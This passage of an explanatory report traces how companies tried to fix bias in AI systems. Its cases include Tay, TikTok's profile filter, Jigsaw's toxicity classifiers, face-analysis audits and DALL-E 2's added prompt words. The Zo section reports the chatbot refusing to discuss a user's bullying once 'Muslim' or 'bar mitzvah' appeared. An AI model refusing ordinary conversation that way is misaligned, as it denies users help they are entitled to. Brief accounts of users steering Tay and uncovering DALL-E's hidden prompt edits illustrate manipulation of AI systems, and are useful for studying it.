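General progress did not close the gap either. BLIP-2 beat CLIP on standard image tasks, but its harmful labels fell more disproportionately on people with dark skin. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports that enlarging a model's training set from 400 million to about 2 billion samples slightly improved its accuracy on a standard test, while its average score for the label "criminal" on Black men's faces rose from 0.22 to 0.65. These findings weaken the assumption that Google's fault must have disappeared as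 image models improved. This evidence is indirect because Google may have trained specifically against the error, and none of these studies tested its products.

### Searching for monkeys in 2026

In September 2024, Google began giving some users early access to Ask Photos, a Google Photos search feature that uses its Gemini models to answer questions such as "What did we eat in Bangkok?" *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, June 2026) reported complaints that Ask Photos struggled with simple tasks, including finding a picture of a monkey at the zoo.

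The complaint is anecdotal, and poor search explains it as well as the old block does. Users had similar trouble with many other subjects. PhoneArena's *Gemini broke Google Photos search, and users aren't happy* quotes one who could no longer find photos by the text in them, and Google acknowledged feedback that simple searches such as "beach" or "dogs" should return more photos. In Android Authority's *If Google Photos search feels worse lately, try this simple fix* (2026), the writer switched Ask Photos off and found the results much more predictable.

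A user could test which explanation is right in a few minutes by switching to the classic search and looking for "monkey", "capuchin", "lemur" and "koala" in an album that contained all of them. The likely cause would be a block if only the first two searches failed, and poor search quality if "koala" failed too. None of these reports describes anyone trying this.

A complaint from August 2026 looks more like the effect of a blocked-word list. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user who got no results for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints", although "hemp" brought up the same pictures. Wired found the same pattern in 2018, when the app could find a capuchin unless the search also contained "monkey". Android Authority attributes the problem to safety filters meant for Gemini's chatbot answers, but the user said the classic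 search failed too, which those filters would not explain. This is one person's account, and Google had not responded when the article appeared.

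## 2016 to 2021: filters against racist text block harmless speech

Google's block on primate words kept users of its photo app from finding some zoo pictures. When companies applied similar filters to conversation, they often harmed the people the filters were meant to protect. Between 2016 and 2021, this happened both with rules developers wrote by hand and with rules classifiers learned from labelled comments.

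### From Tay to Zo

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter, where it could learn from its conversations. Fortune (2016) reported the next day that Tay had denied the Holocaust, and BloombergQuint's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reports that users got it to call for lynching. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay sent over 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours between its first message and its last.

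Tay already had some filters. According to New America, it had prepared responses on sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner after police put him in a chokehold. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) apologises for the tweets and attributes them to a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability the company had overlooked. It doesn't say what the vulnerability was. Quartz's *Microsoft's politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* identifies two weaknesses. Tay absorbed new material from users immediately, and its "repeat after me" function let anyone dictate a tweet.

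Both weaknesses let strangers control what the bot said, and a developer could remove them without banning any subject. Pandorabots, which hosts chatbots, lets its bots remember details within a conversation but requires a human supervisor to approve anything they retain for other users. Microsoft may have taken similar steps with Tay's successor, Zo, which appeared a few months later on Messenger, Kik and other services. But the change users could see was that Zo avoided certain subjects.

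Quartz's writer chatted with Zo on and off for more than a year. Zo responded to "I get bullied sometimes" with sympathy and asked what had happened, but it answered "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" with "so i really have no interest in chatting about religion". It dismissed a user who said that a song had "played at my bar mitzvah", yet readily discussed going to church on Sunday. It responded negatively to the names Iraq and Iran even in a greeting, and it left the conversation if the user kept returning to a forbidden subject.

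The two bullying messages differ by only three words, so they are good evidence that Zo was reacting to the word "Muslim" and not to what the user said about Muslims. The replies also looked canned, which suggests a hand-written list. Microsoft did not confirm this. Its spokesperson described a mixture of machine learning, "semantic models", rules and human intervention, and the company declined to explain the reaction to "bar mitzvah". Quartz says Zo's engineers deliberately blocked Jewish concepts. Alternatively, someone may have blocked "Jews" and a semantic model extended the block to related words.

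The block was broad, but it did not always stop Zo from insulting a religion. BuzzFeed News reported that Zo called the Quran "very violent" in a chat with one of its reporters, although Microsoft had programmed the bot to avoid politics and religion. Yet a Muslim teenager who told Zo about being bullied could get no sympathy. After Quartz contacted Microsoft, Zo reacted somewhat less harshly to a few terms. When someone mentioned Jews or Arabs, it would try to change the subject, but still eventually left the conversation.

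### TikTok's rule about "black" and "die"

In July 2021 Ziggi Tyler, a Black comedian, tried to edit his profile in TikTok's Creator Marketplace, a trial service that connected popular creators with sponsors. Gizmodo reports that he wanted to mention his race to attract advertisers interested in racial justice. The form rejected "Black Lives Matter", "Black success" and "I am a Black man" as inappropriate content. *TikTok’s algorithm misreads creator’s pro-Black profile as a threat* (Smith, 2021) reports that the form accepted "pro-white" and "supporting white supremacy". Business Insider describes a later video in which it also accepted "I am a neo Nazi".

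TikTok apologised, said it had fixed the error and temporarily stopped all creators from changing their profiles. It explained that the filter looked for phrases typical of hate speech but was "erroneously set to flag phrases without respect to word order". In Tyler's profile, the filter had combined "black" with the letters "die" in "audience". TikTok told Gizmodo that the filter would also have blocked "ingredients for blackberry pies" and a sentence about a medieval plague and black fleas.

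These examples point to a second mistake that TikTok's statement did not mention. "Ingredients" and "medieval" also contain "die", so the filter must have been matching strings of letters instead of whole words. Fixing only the word order would not have helped Tyler if "Black" came before "audience" in his profile. The table applies three versions of the rule to invented texts.

| Text | "Black" and "die" in any order, even inside other words | "Black" before "die", even inside other words | "Black" and "die" as whole words |
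|---|---|---|---|
| "Black comedian, young audience" | Blocked | Blocked | Accepted |
| "Ingredients for blackberry pie" | Blocked | Accepted | Accepted |
| "Too many Black men die young" | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| A threat against Black people that uses "kill" | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

Matching whole words works best, but it still blocks a remark about public health and misses any threat that uses a different verb. TikTok could have caught more threats by adding verbs, but each would also block some harmless phrases. Adding "hang", for instance, would block "Black creators who hang out in Brooklyn".

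TikTok's account fits most of what Tyler found. TheGrio's *TikTok algorithm stops user from posting about BLM in viral video* (2021) reports that the form accepted "Asian lives matter", "Latino lives matter" and "Arab lives matter", while Tyler said it flagged "African American" as well as "Black". A rule that blocked "die" in combination with a short list of names for Black people would produce these results, provided that "audience", which contains "die", stayed in his profile throughout the tests. It would also accept "neo Nazi", because that phrase names no group on the list. Someone at TikTok had apparently tried to catch death threats against Black people, but the rule also caught harmless phrases that mentioned them.

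### Words that stand in for abuse

Platforms that handle millions of comments need something more flexible than a list of phrases. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, developed Perspective, which scores how toxic a comment is. Vanian (2019) reported in *Google’s Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem* that Perspective was helping to police comments on sites such as The New York Times.

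Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that Jigsaw's early classifiers gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The team had trained the classifiers on 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion.

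The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the team's test set were toxic. If the training set had the same share, about 58% of its comments containing "gay" were toxic (3% × 9.6% ÷ 0.5%). The last column of the table gives the same estimate for other words. Its figures are approximate because the published frequencies are rounded.

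| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of comments with the word that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |

In "I am a gay man", "gay" is the model's only strong evidence of whether the comment is abusive, because the other four words are common in every kind of comment. In the training data, "gay" usually appeared in abusive comments. Dixon and colleagues note that their models could take context into account, but the data contained too few harmless uses of the word to make this necessary. "Black" and "white" were barely more frequent in toxic comments than elsewhere, so this data set gave a model much less reason to treat words for race as abusive.

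The researchers then tried to correct the imbalance by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly, until the share of toxic examples for each word matched that of the data as a whole. They also matched the passages by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and a model could otherwise have learned that only long texts containing "gay" were harmless. As a control, they trained other models with 4,620 randomly chosen passages. They trained each version ten times.

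To test the models, they made 77,000 examples by putting identity words into template sentences such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". They compared the model's false alarm rate for each word with its rate across all the words, then added up the differences. The total fell 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94. With the random passages it rose slightly, to 77.72, so extra text alone did not explain the improvement. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed. The gaps between words in how often the model missed real abuse also narrowed, even though adding only harmless examples could easily have made the models too lenient.

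This was a partial success, and the templates probably made the task easier than real conversation would. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) warns that such test sentences cover only the terms someone chose and are unlikely to capture the many ways people discuss identity. As an alternative, the paper introduces a set of 1.8 million real comments, 450,000 of which are labeled with the groups they mention.

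Another approach is to compare sentences that differ only in the group they name. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give the example of classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. One remedy they propose is "blindness", which hides from the model which identity word a comment contains. This would make the two scores equal, but it could cause new errors with words that have several meanings. If the software replaced every identity word with the same placeholder, the chess comment "black attacks white" would read like a report of one group attacking another. Dixon and colleagues had left this kind of ambiguity for future work, giving the example "white vs black".

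### Dialect and the people who label the data

A classifier can also penalise Black writers who never mention race. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined posts in African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans and some other people use. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand the second sentence as harmless.

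The team trained classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect with software trained on 60 million geotagged tweets and US census data to recognise the words typical of different areas. The classifiers flagged harmless tweets in AAE far more often than harmless tweets in the English typical of white users.

| Training data | Type of error | Tweets in AAE | Tweets in white-aligned English |
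|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets | Labels a non-offensive tweet offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 24,783 tweets | Labels an offensive or hateful tweet harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| 99,996 tweets | Labels a non-abusive tweet abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

The second row shows that the same classifier was more lenient towards white-aligned English and missed more of the abuse written in it. An ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed this bias. On the smaller collection, the classifier labelled 94.3% of AAE tweets correctly, compared with 87.5% of white-aligned ones. Crowdworkers had labelled more than three-quarters of that collection offensive, and AAE correlated strongly with that label. A classifier that called nearly every AAE tweet offensive would therefore agree with most of the crowdworkers' labels.

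Part of the problem may lie in how researchers gathered the tweets. For the smaller collection, they searched Twitter for 1,000 terms from a database of hate speech. Sap and colleagues point out that some communities have reclaimed slurs, and such a search would pick up friendly uses of these words along with the insults.

The labels were also questionable, because crowdworkers had seen each tweet without knowing its author or dialect. Sap and colleagues asked new workers to judge 1,351 tweets under different instructions. Without any information about dialect, workers said that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when they were told the dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. When workers were asked whether the tweets offended them personally, only the instruction about race made a statistically significant difference,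 lowering the figure from 26.9% to 18.0%.

Three-quarters of these workers were white, and the researchers acknowledge that some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment measured only people's labels, so it does not show how much a classifier trained on them would improve. It does suggest that the 46.3% figure is too low, because the researchers counted a flag as wrong only if it contradicted the original label, and some of those labels were probably wrong in the same way as the flags.

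The false alarms that Dixon and colleagues found came from missing training examples, which Jigsaw could supply. The training tweets already included the dialect, but their labels were wrong, so adding more tweets labeled the same way would only have reinforced the error.

### The chess channel

On 28 June 2020, a live YouTube interview with the chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura cut out. The host was Antonio Radić, a Croatian chess player whose channel had more than a million subscribers. YouTube told viewers it had removed the video for "harmful and dangerous" content. *Why a YouTube Chat About Chess Got Flagged for Hate Speech* (Knight, 2021) describes a discussion of the King's Indian Defense, a chess opening, as the most provocative part of the interview. The video came back after 24 hours.

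YouTube never gave a more specific reason. Radić guessed that talk of "black against white" had set off a filter at a politically tense time, a month after the police killing of George Floyd. Some newspapers then reported his guess as fact, and the AI Incident Database lists a headline stating that YouTube's AI had mistaken the discussion for racism. The guess is plausible, but the phrase "harmful and dangerous" does not refer to race or hatred, and Radić could not have told if the fault was in an unrelated check.

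The incident prompted a study at Carnegie Mellon University. For *Are Chess Discussions Racist?* (2020), Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh collected 681,995 comments on 8,818 videos from five popular chess channels and ran two existing hate speech classifiers on them. One flagged 1.25% of the comments and the other 0.43%. The researchers then checked 1,000 flagged comments by hand and found that 82.4% of the flags were wrong.

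That percentage does not prove that chess vocabulary caused the errors, because hateful comments are presumably as rare on a chess channel as photos of gorillas are in family albums. If 250 of 100,000 comments are hateful, a classifier that catches 200 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will be wrong in 83% of its flags. Evidence against chess vocabulary would have to include how often the same classifiers flag harmless comments on other subjects, such as gardening.

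For the people who wrote the comments, the low overall rate of flagging matters more than the 82.4%, because even the stricter classifier did not flag almost 99% of comments. If a moderator checks every flag, the errors mostly waste the moderator's time, but a platform that deletes flagged comments automatically would remove thousands of harmless ones from these five channels. The study also does not explain the suspension, because it tested other people's classifiers on written comments, while YouTube had removed a live video using a system it has not described.

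### Teaching a language model to avoid toxic text

Biased labels can also damage systems that write text. Language models are trained on text that includes abusive web pages, so researchers have developed several ways to "detoxify" their output. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four of these methods to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

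The simplest method generated ten continuations of a text and kept the one that a toxicity classifier scored lowest. PPLM used a classifier to steer the model away from toxic words as it wrote, and GeDi used a second language model to do the same. The fourth method trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic comments. All four relied, directly or indirectly, on comments that people had labelled as toxic or not.

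Xu and colleagues measured the side effects mainly with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely words at every step. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups.

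Stronger detoxification widened the gap. GPT-2's perplexity on AAE was already about three times its perplexity on white-aligned English. Increasing the strength of GeDi's steering raised that ratio to almost 400, at which point the model was practically unable to follow the dialect.

They also gave the models the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity but usually lowered the quality of the writing, which was consistently worse when the prompt was in AAE. The models were especially likely to change the subject. Xu and colleagues compare this with Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam, although Zo's developers had chosen the subjects it avoided and nobody had set GPT-2 to avoid a dialect.

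The method that retrained GPT-2 illustrates a risk of fixes that change a model's weights. The training text lacked much of the harmless AAE that crowdworkers had wrongly marked as toxic. The researchers argue that retraining therefore removed the dialect from the model along with the abuse.

The exact size of these effects is less certain. Xu and colleagues chose harmless tweets for their tests using Perspective, which has the same kind of bias. They also trained on comments from news sites and tested on tweets, which probably explains part of the general loss of quality. Neither problem easily explains why the loss grew so much faster for AAE as steering became stronger.

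### Written rules and learned rules

TikTok's developers could read their filter's rule, just as Google's could read the list of primate words, and within days TikTok had examples of other blocked texts ready for journalists. Jigsaw's researchers had no written rule to read, so they needed tens of thousands of test sentences to measure how their model behaved. Their fix left most of the disparity in place.

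Even a readable rule can fail on cases its author didn't consider. Nobody at TikTok seems to have tried the filter on a profile containing "Black" and "audience", which must be one of the most likely combinations on a site where creators describe their followers to sponsors. Testing a few real profiles from Black users would have exposed the mistake. Learned classifiers depend somewhat less on foresight, since no one has to list every insult. But someone at Jigsaw still had to notice the problem with "gay", list 51 identity terms and find harmless examples for those that needed them. Words missing from the list didn't get any added examples.

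Mistakes in labelled data also spread to more systems. TikTok's filter affected one form in one trial service, but researchers and companies reuse collections of labelled comments for years. A crowdworker's misreading of African American English (AAE) can end up in a comment filter, then in a language model detoxified with that filter, and even in the test meant to reveal the problem.

These classifiers and language models are old, so their error rates are not a reliable guide to those of moderation systems in 2026. Today's language models learn from far more text, including much about chess, and probably make fewer mistakes over words with an obvious second meaning. The problem with identity words did not disappear quickly, though. In 2024, *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* used the Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's study to examine why classifiers tend to flag mentions of groups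 such as "queer" people. Better understanding of context also does little to correct wrong labels, because a more capable model can learn the raters' misjudgements more accurately. Chatbots released after these studies still showed prejudice against speakers of AAE in indirect tests, even when they answered direct questions about Black people favourably.

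## 2018 to 2020: retraining a system compared with hiding its errors

Jigsaw's researchers could check their fix because they had the classifier and its training data. Outsiders usually have to judge a commercial product by its answers alone. Between 2018 and 2020, tests of face analysis, word embeddings and Google's image labelling gave outsiders more evidence.

### An audit of face analysis

The clearest success came in software that guesses a person's gender from a photo. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Joy Buolamwini was the student who had needed a white mask for a face detector to respond to her.

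The researchers made their own test set because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the subjects in one existing set and 86.2% in another. A product could fail on dark-skinned women and still score well. The new set contained official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist sorted the portraits by skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the top three types as darker. They used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and each includes many skin tones.

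In April and May 2017, the products classified 88% to 94% of all the faces correctly. But they misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, which could have explained part of this pattern. The researchers therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the portraits were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. They found the same pattern there. Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. Skin colour may not be the whole cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest it may be associated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training photos.

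They sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them two months later. All three companies released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | In the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
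| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

The set included about 271 darker-skinned women, so Face++'s mistakes on them fell from about 93 to 11. In 2018 Amazon and Kairos were still about as bad as the other three had been a year earlier, which suggests that public criticism sped up the repairs. The comparison doesn't prove this, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017 and the auditors had not chosen the companies at random.

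### Better answers or fewer answers

The new versions from all three companies were better at telling male and female faces apart. A company could have lowered its error rate for women without improving what its software had learned. In 2017 Face++ misclassified only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, so it evidently tended to classify dark-skinned faces as male. Requiring a higher score before labelling a face male would have corrected many of the errors on women but caused more errors on men. Instead, the error rate for men as a whole also fell slightly at all three companies.

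Withholding doubtful answers would also have lowered the error rate, because the auditors excluded photos for which a product returned no answer. But to reach 4.1% by this method alone, Face++ would have had to withhold about 86 of its 93 wrong answers and none of its right ones. This is unlikely, because software that could identify its mistakes that precisely would probably not have made them.

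IBM's figures show how much withholding answers can lower a reported error rate. In its own version of the audit, the company reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the auditors' 17%. IBM had counted only the answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence, while the auditors had counted them all. Both figures may be correct, but the 17% rate is the relevant one for a customer who needs an answer for every photo.

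The companies' statements suggest that new training data was the main cause of the improvement. Microsoft described changes to its training data, and IBM wrote that AI systems are "only as effective as the data they're trained on". Neither company gave enough detail for outsiders to separate the effect of new photos from that of new algorithms.

The auditors had not given the companies their test photos, so the improvement did not come simply from memorising them. Still, parliaments publish these portraits on their websites, and IBM built a similar test, so some of the gain may be specific to well-lit official portraits.

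### Subtracting gender from word embeddings

Researchers cannot inspect the inside of a commercial face product, but many word embeddings are public. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied one that represents each word by 300 numbers, learned from Google News articles. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, and the differences between words often correspond to relationships. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can use arithmetic to solve "man is to king as woman is to what?" The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" with "homemaker".

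The team's remedy used the same property. The differences between "he" and "she" and between other gendered pairs point in roughly the same direction, and a word's position along this direction measures how male or female its associations are. The method sets that position to zero for every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse". It then adjusts the pairs so that "nurse" is exactly as far from "he" as from "she". Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender.

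In an invented example, each word has three numbers, the first of which measures gender. "Nurse" is (−0.6, 0.7, 0.2), "receptionist" is (−0.5, 0.6, 0.3) and "captain" is (0.6, 0.2, 0.7). The method changes each first number to zero and keeps the other two. "Nurse" is then at a distance of 0.14 from "receptionist" and 0.71 from "captain". A program given only the changed numbers can still group the two stereotypically female jobs together and separate them from the stereotypically male one.

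In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg measured how much of this grouping remained in real embeddings. They took the 2,500 words with the strongest original male associations and the 2,500 with the strongest female ones, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them, and had it predict the original association of the other 4,000. It was right 98.3% of the time before the subtraction and 88.9% afterwards, compared with 50% for guessing. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words than to explicitly masculine ones, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

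They also tested embeddings that another team had trained from scratch with a method meant to concentrate gender in a single number, which users could then drop. The classifier still recovered the association for 96.5% of words. Both methods targeted one measure of gender and left most of the pattern behind it in place.

Some of that pattern is harmless. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "mathematician" and "geometry" are both associated with men but would belong together anyway, as would "nurse" and "caregiver". The 88.9% figure does not separate such links from stereotypes. The distinction may not help much with a program that screens job applications, though. If the program learns from past decisions that favoured men, it can select for words that are common in men's applications without using gender directly.

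*Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police* (Manzini, Lim and colleagues, 2019) extended the subtraction from gender to race and religion, using embeddings trained on about 56 million sentences from American Reddit users. The embeddings produced analogies that linked "black" with "homeless" and "caucasian" with "servicemen". The team measured bias as the average distance between words for racial groups and words from stereotypes, where 1 means they are unrelated. Full subtraction raised the average distance from 0.892 to 0.925, and a version that also tried to preserve the original distances between words raised it to 0.985.

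As with gender, words with similar racial biases still clustered together after the subtraction, though subtracting more directions weakened this pattern. The percentages from the gender study do not carry over to race. Race is also harder to subtract because it has no two opposite ends like "he" and "she", and a direction calculated from "black" and "white" could pick up meanings unrelated to people. Manzini and colleagues also took their stereotypes from American studies that may not apply elsewhere.

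Removing biased associations from a system may be the wrong aim. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, a 2019 review, relays an argument by Caliskan and colleagues that debiasing word embeddings limits what a system can perceive instead of teaching it to act fairly. A program meant to spot job advertisements that discourage women, for example, needs information about which words people associate with men.

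### The thermometer and the gun

In early April 2020, when officials were checking travellers' temperatures because of the coronavirus, the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch tested Google's Vision service on pictures of hand-held thermometers. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* describes two comparisons. In the first, the service applied the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a thermometer and "electronic device" to a similar picture with a light-skinned person. In the second, it applied "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer, but "monocular" after someone covered the hand with a salmon-coloured overlay.

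The second comparison is stronger because only the colour of the hand changed. It shows that the colour could change the result for that picture, but not how often this happened. Agathe Balayn, who was studying bias in automated systems at Delft University of Technology, tried several more images and concluded that this might be "a case of inaccuracy without a statistical bias". She said that nobody could call the system biased without more rigorous testing. AlgorithmWatch suspected that the training photos had shown dark-skinned people in violent scenes more often, but it had no access to the photos.

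The label "monocular" was wrong too. Most image collections contained very few hand-held thermometers, so the service probably could not reliably identify the object and relied on the rest of the picture.

By 6 April the "gun" label was gone. Tracy Frey, a director at Google, called the result "unacceptable" and apologised. She said the company had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, with "no evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone". Google had "adjusted the confidence scores" to make the service's firearm labels more accurate.

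This was most likely a suppression fix. The statement mentions neither new training photos nor a new model, and a company that had retrained its system within days would probably have said so. Adjusting the scores could have made firearm labels harder to trigger without improving how the service recognised thermometers or hands. Suppose the service shows any label scoring above 60%, and "gun" scores 65% for the dark hand and 50% for the lightened one. Raising the threshold to 75% hides the error, but the colour of the hand still changes the score by 15 points.

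### A test for telling the two fixes apart

After a fix, the system may be able to tell the hard cases apart, or it may only hide the bad output. To find out which, a tester has to include cases where the suppressed label would be correct. The table gives invented results for 100 photos of thermometers and 100 of guns, all in dark-skinned hands.

| Version of the system | Thermometers labelled "gun" | Guns labelled "gun" |
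|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 20 | 90 |
| Higher bar for "gun" | 2 | 60 |
| "Gun" label removed | 0 | 0 |
| Retrained on more thermometers and hands | 2 | 92 |

A tester who used only photos of thermometers would conclude that all three fixes worked and that removing the label worked best. Testing with photos of guns as well shows that raising the threshold reduces false gun labels but makes the system miss a third of the guns it used to find. Removing the label, as Google did with "gorilla" in Photos, stops the system from identifying any guns. Only retraining made it better at telling thermometers from guns.

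A missed gun label could matter far more in a weapon detector than in a photo archive. According to Deborah Raji, some American schools, concert halls and supermarkets use such detectors. She told AlgorithmWatch that most of these systems resemble Google's and "could easily have the same biases". An operator who raised the confidence threshold for an alert to avoid flagging innocent people would also miss more weapons.

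The tester should repeat the comparison with light-skinned hands and use photos the developers have not seen. The tester should also count refusals, because a system can improve its score by answering only the easy cases, as IBM's figure of 3.46% illustrates.

For other products, some cases should get the same result. A program that screens job applications should distinguish qualified applicants from unqualified ones, but it should not change an applicant's score when "softball" replaces "football" among the hobbies. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football" in their embedding, probably because both have female associations. A test that only checks whether "receptionist" is equally close to "he" and "she" would miss that link. A tester with access to the embedding can look for such links by training a second classifier, as Gonen and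 Goldberg did, but a tester without access has to guess which words might have them.

### What retraining costs and leaves undone

Even when done well, making training data more representative takes many more photos than the few that prompted the fix. Buolamwini and Gebru had three people and a dermatologist label 1,270 portraits just to test the products. Training usually takes far more, and the companies that most need photos of dark-skinned people start with too few.

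Some retraining efforts collected faces in ways that harmed the people they were meant to help. After the first audit, IBM built a collection of about a million faces from Flickr photos. The photographers had allowed others to reuse their pictures, but the people in them had not agreed to be in a face recognition data set. In 2019 Google wanted more people with dark skin in the data for a face recognition feature on Android phones. According to The New York Times, contractors hired to collect the scans reportedly targeted homeless people and students, which Google executives called "very disturbing". Blocking a label avoids this problem because it requires no new faces.

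Some errors remained after retraining. IBM's new version still misclassified about one darker-skinned woman in six, and these women still had the highest error rate of any group at all three companies. Microsoft's 1.5% error rate was measured on portraits of people facing the camera in decent light. Buolamwini and Gebru had expected higher error rates on more varied pictures.

A better gender classifier doesn't necessarily come with better face recognition. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied 189 algorithms, including how well they judged whether two photos showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. False match rates were often highest for African American women, the group for whom gender classification had improved so much.

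## 2022 and 2023: OpenAI adds race and gender words to image requests

Face analysis companies seem to have reduced their products' errors mainly by training them on better photos. In July 2022, OpenAI chose a quicker method for DALL-E 2, a model that generates images from written requests. It changed the requests without changing the model.

### What DALL-E 2 drew by default

An image generator learns from millions of pictures and their captions. If a user asks for "a CEO" without specifying race, gender or age, the model fills in those details based on pictures that had similar captions. OpenAI knew that this produced biased results. AI Incident Database's *How DALL-E 2 reinforces stereotypes* points out that the company's document on the model's risks included biased images for "lawyer" and "flight attendant".

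Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, collected 50 images of people for each of several dozen requests and paid crowdworkers to judge the race, gender and age of the people shown. For the request "person", 70% of DALL-E 2's images showed men and at least 70% showed white people. None showed anyone who looked East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern. Requests for a chief executive or a computer programmer produced almost no women, and for 72% of the occupations tested, no images showed Black people. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) found Black people in 2% of DALL-E 2's portraits of workers, although they make up 12.6% of the US workforce.

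The model exaggerated some of these imbalances. Naik and Nushi found a smaller share of women in its images of chief executives than in US labour statistics or Google's image search. If 85% of captioned photos of chief executives showed men, a generator that matched this proportion would draw 15 women in every 100 images. DALL-E 2 came close to drawing none, as a generator would if it always drew the most typical chief executive.

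### The technique of July 2022

On 18 July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E's images of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". OpenAI applied it "at the system level", meaning in the software around the model, when a request such as "firefighter" described a person without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds with the technique than without it.

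That figure is hard to interpret without a starting point. If the share of users who saw diversity rose twelvefold, it was at most about 8% before the change, but it could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The evaluation, as OpenAI describes it, also measured only diversity, not how often the added variety suited the request.

Outside researchers saw a difference. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) reports that requests naming an occupation now produced a range of skin tones and of typically masculine and feminine features, although many other stereotypes remained. A year later, Naik and Nushi reported far less variety. They used OpenAI's API, which lets programmers use the model from their own software, and the technique may not have been active there, in which case their figures describe the model without the fix.

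### How users worked out the method

OpenAI's announcement did not explain how the technique worked. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang, a researcher at Adobe, gave DALL-E 2 the unfinished request "a person holding a sign that says" and got a picture of a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". When he asked for "pixel art of a person holding a text sign that says", he got a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". A third request, for a stick figure in front of a sign, produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE".

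The likeliest explanation was that OpenAI's software had added these words to the end of each request, where they completed the sentence. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that generated images rarely contained coherent text unless the prompt did. The procedure that users inferred can be written as four steps:

1. Check whether the request describes a person. If it doesn't, send it to the image model unchanged.
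2. Check whether the request already states the person's race and gender. If it does, send it unchanged.
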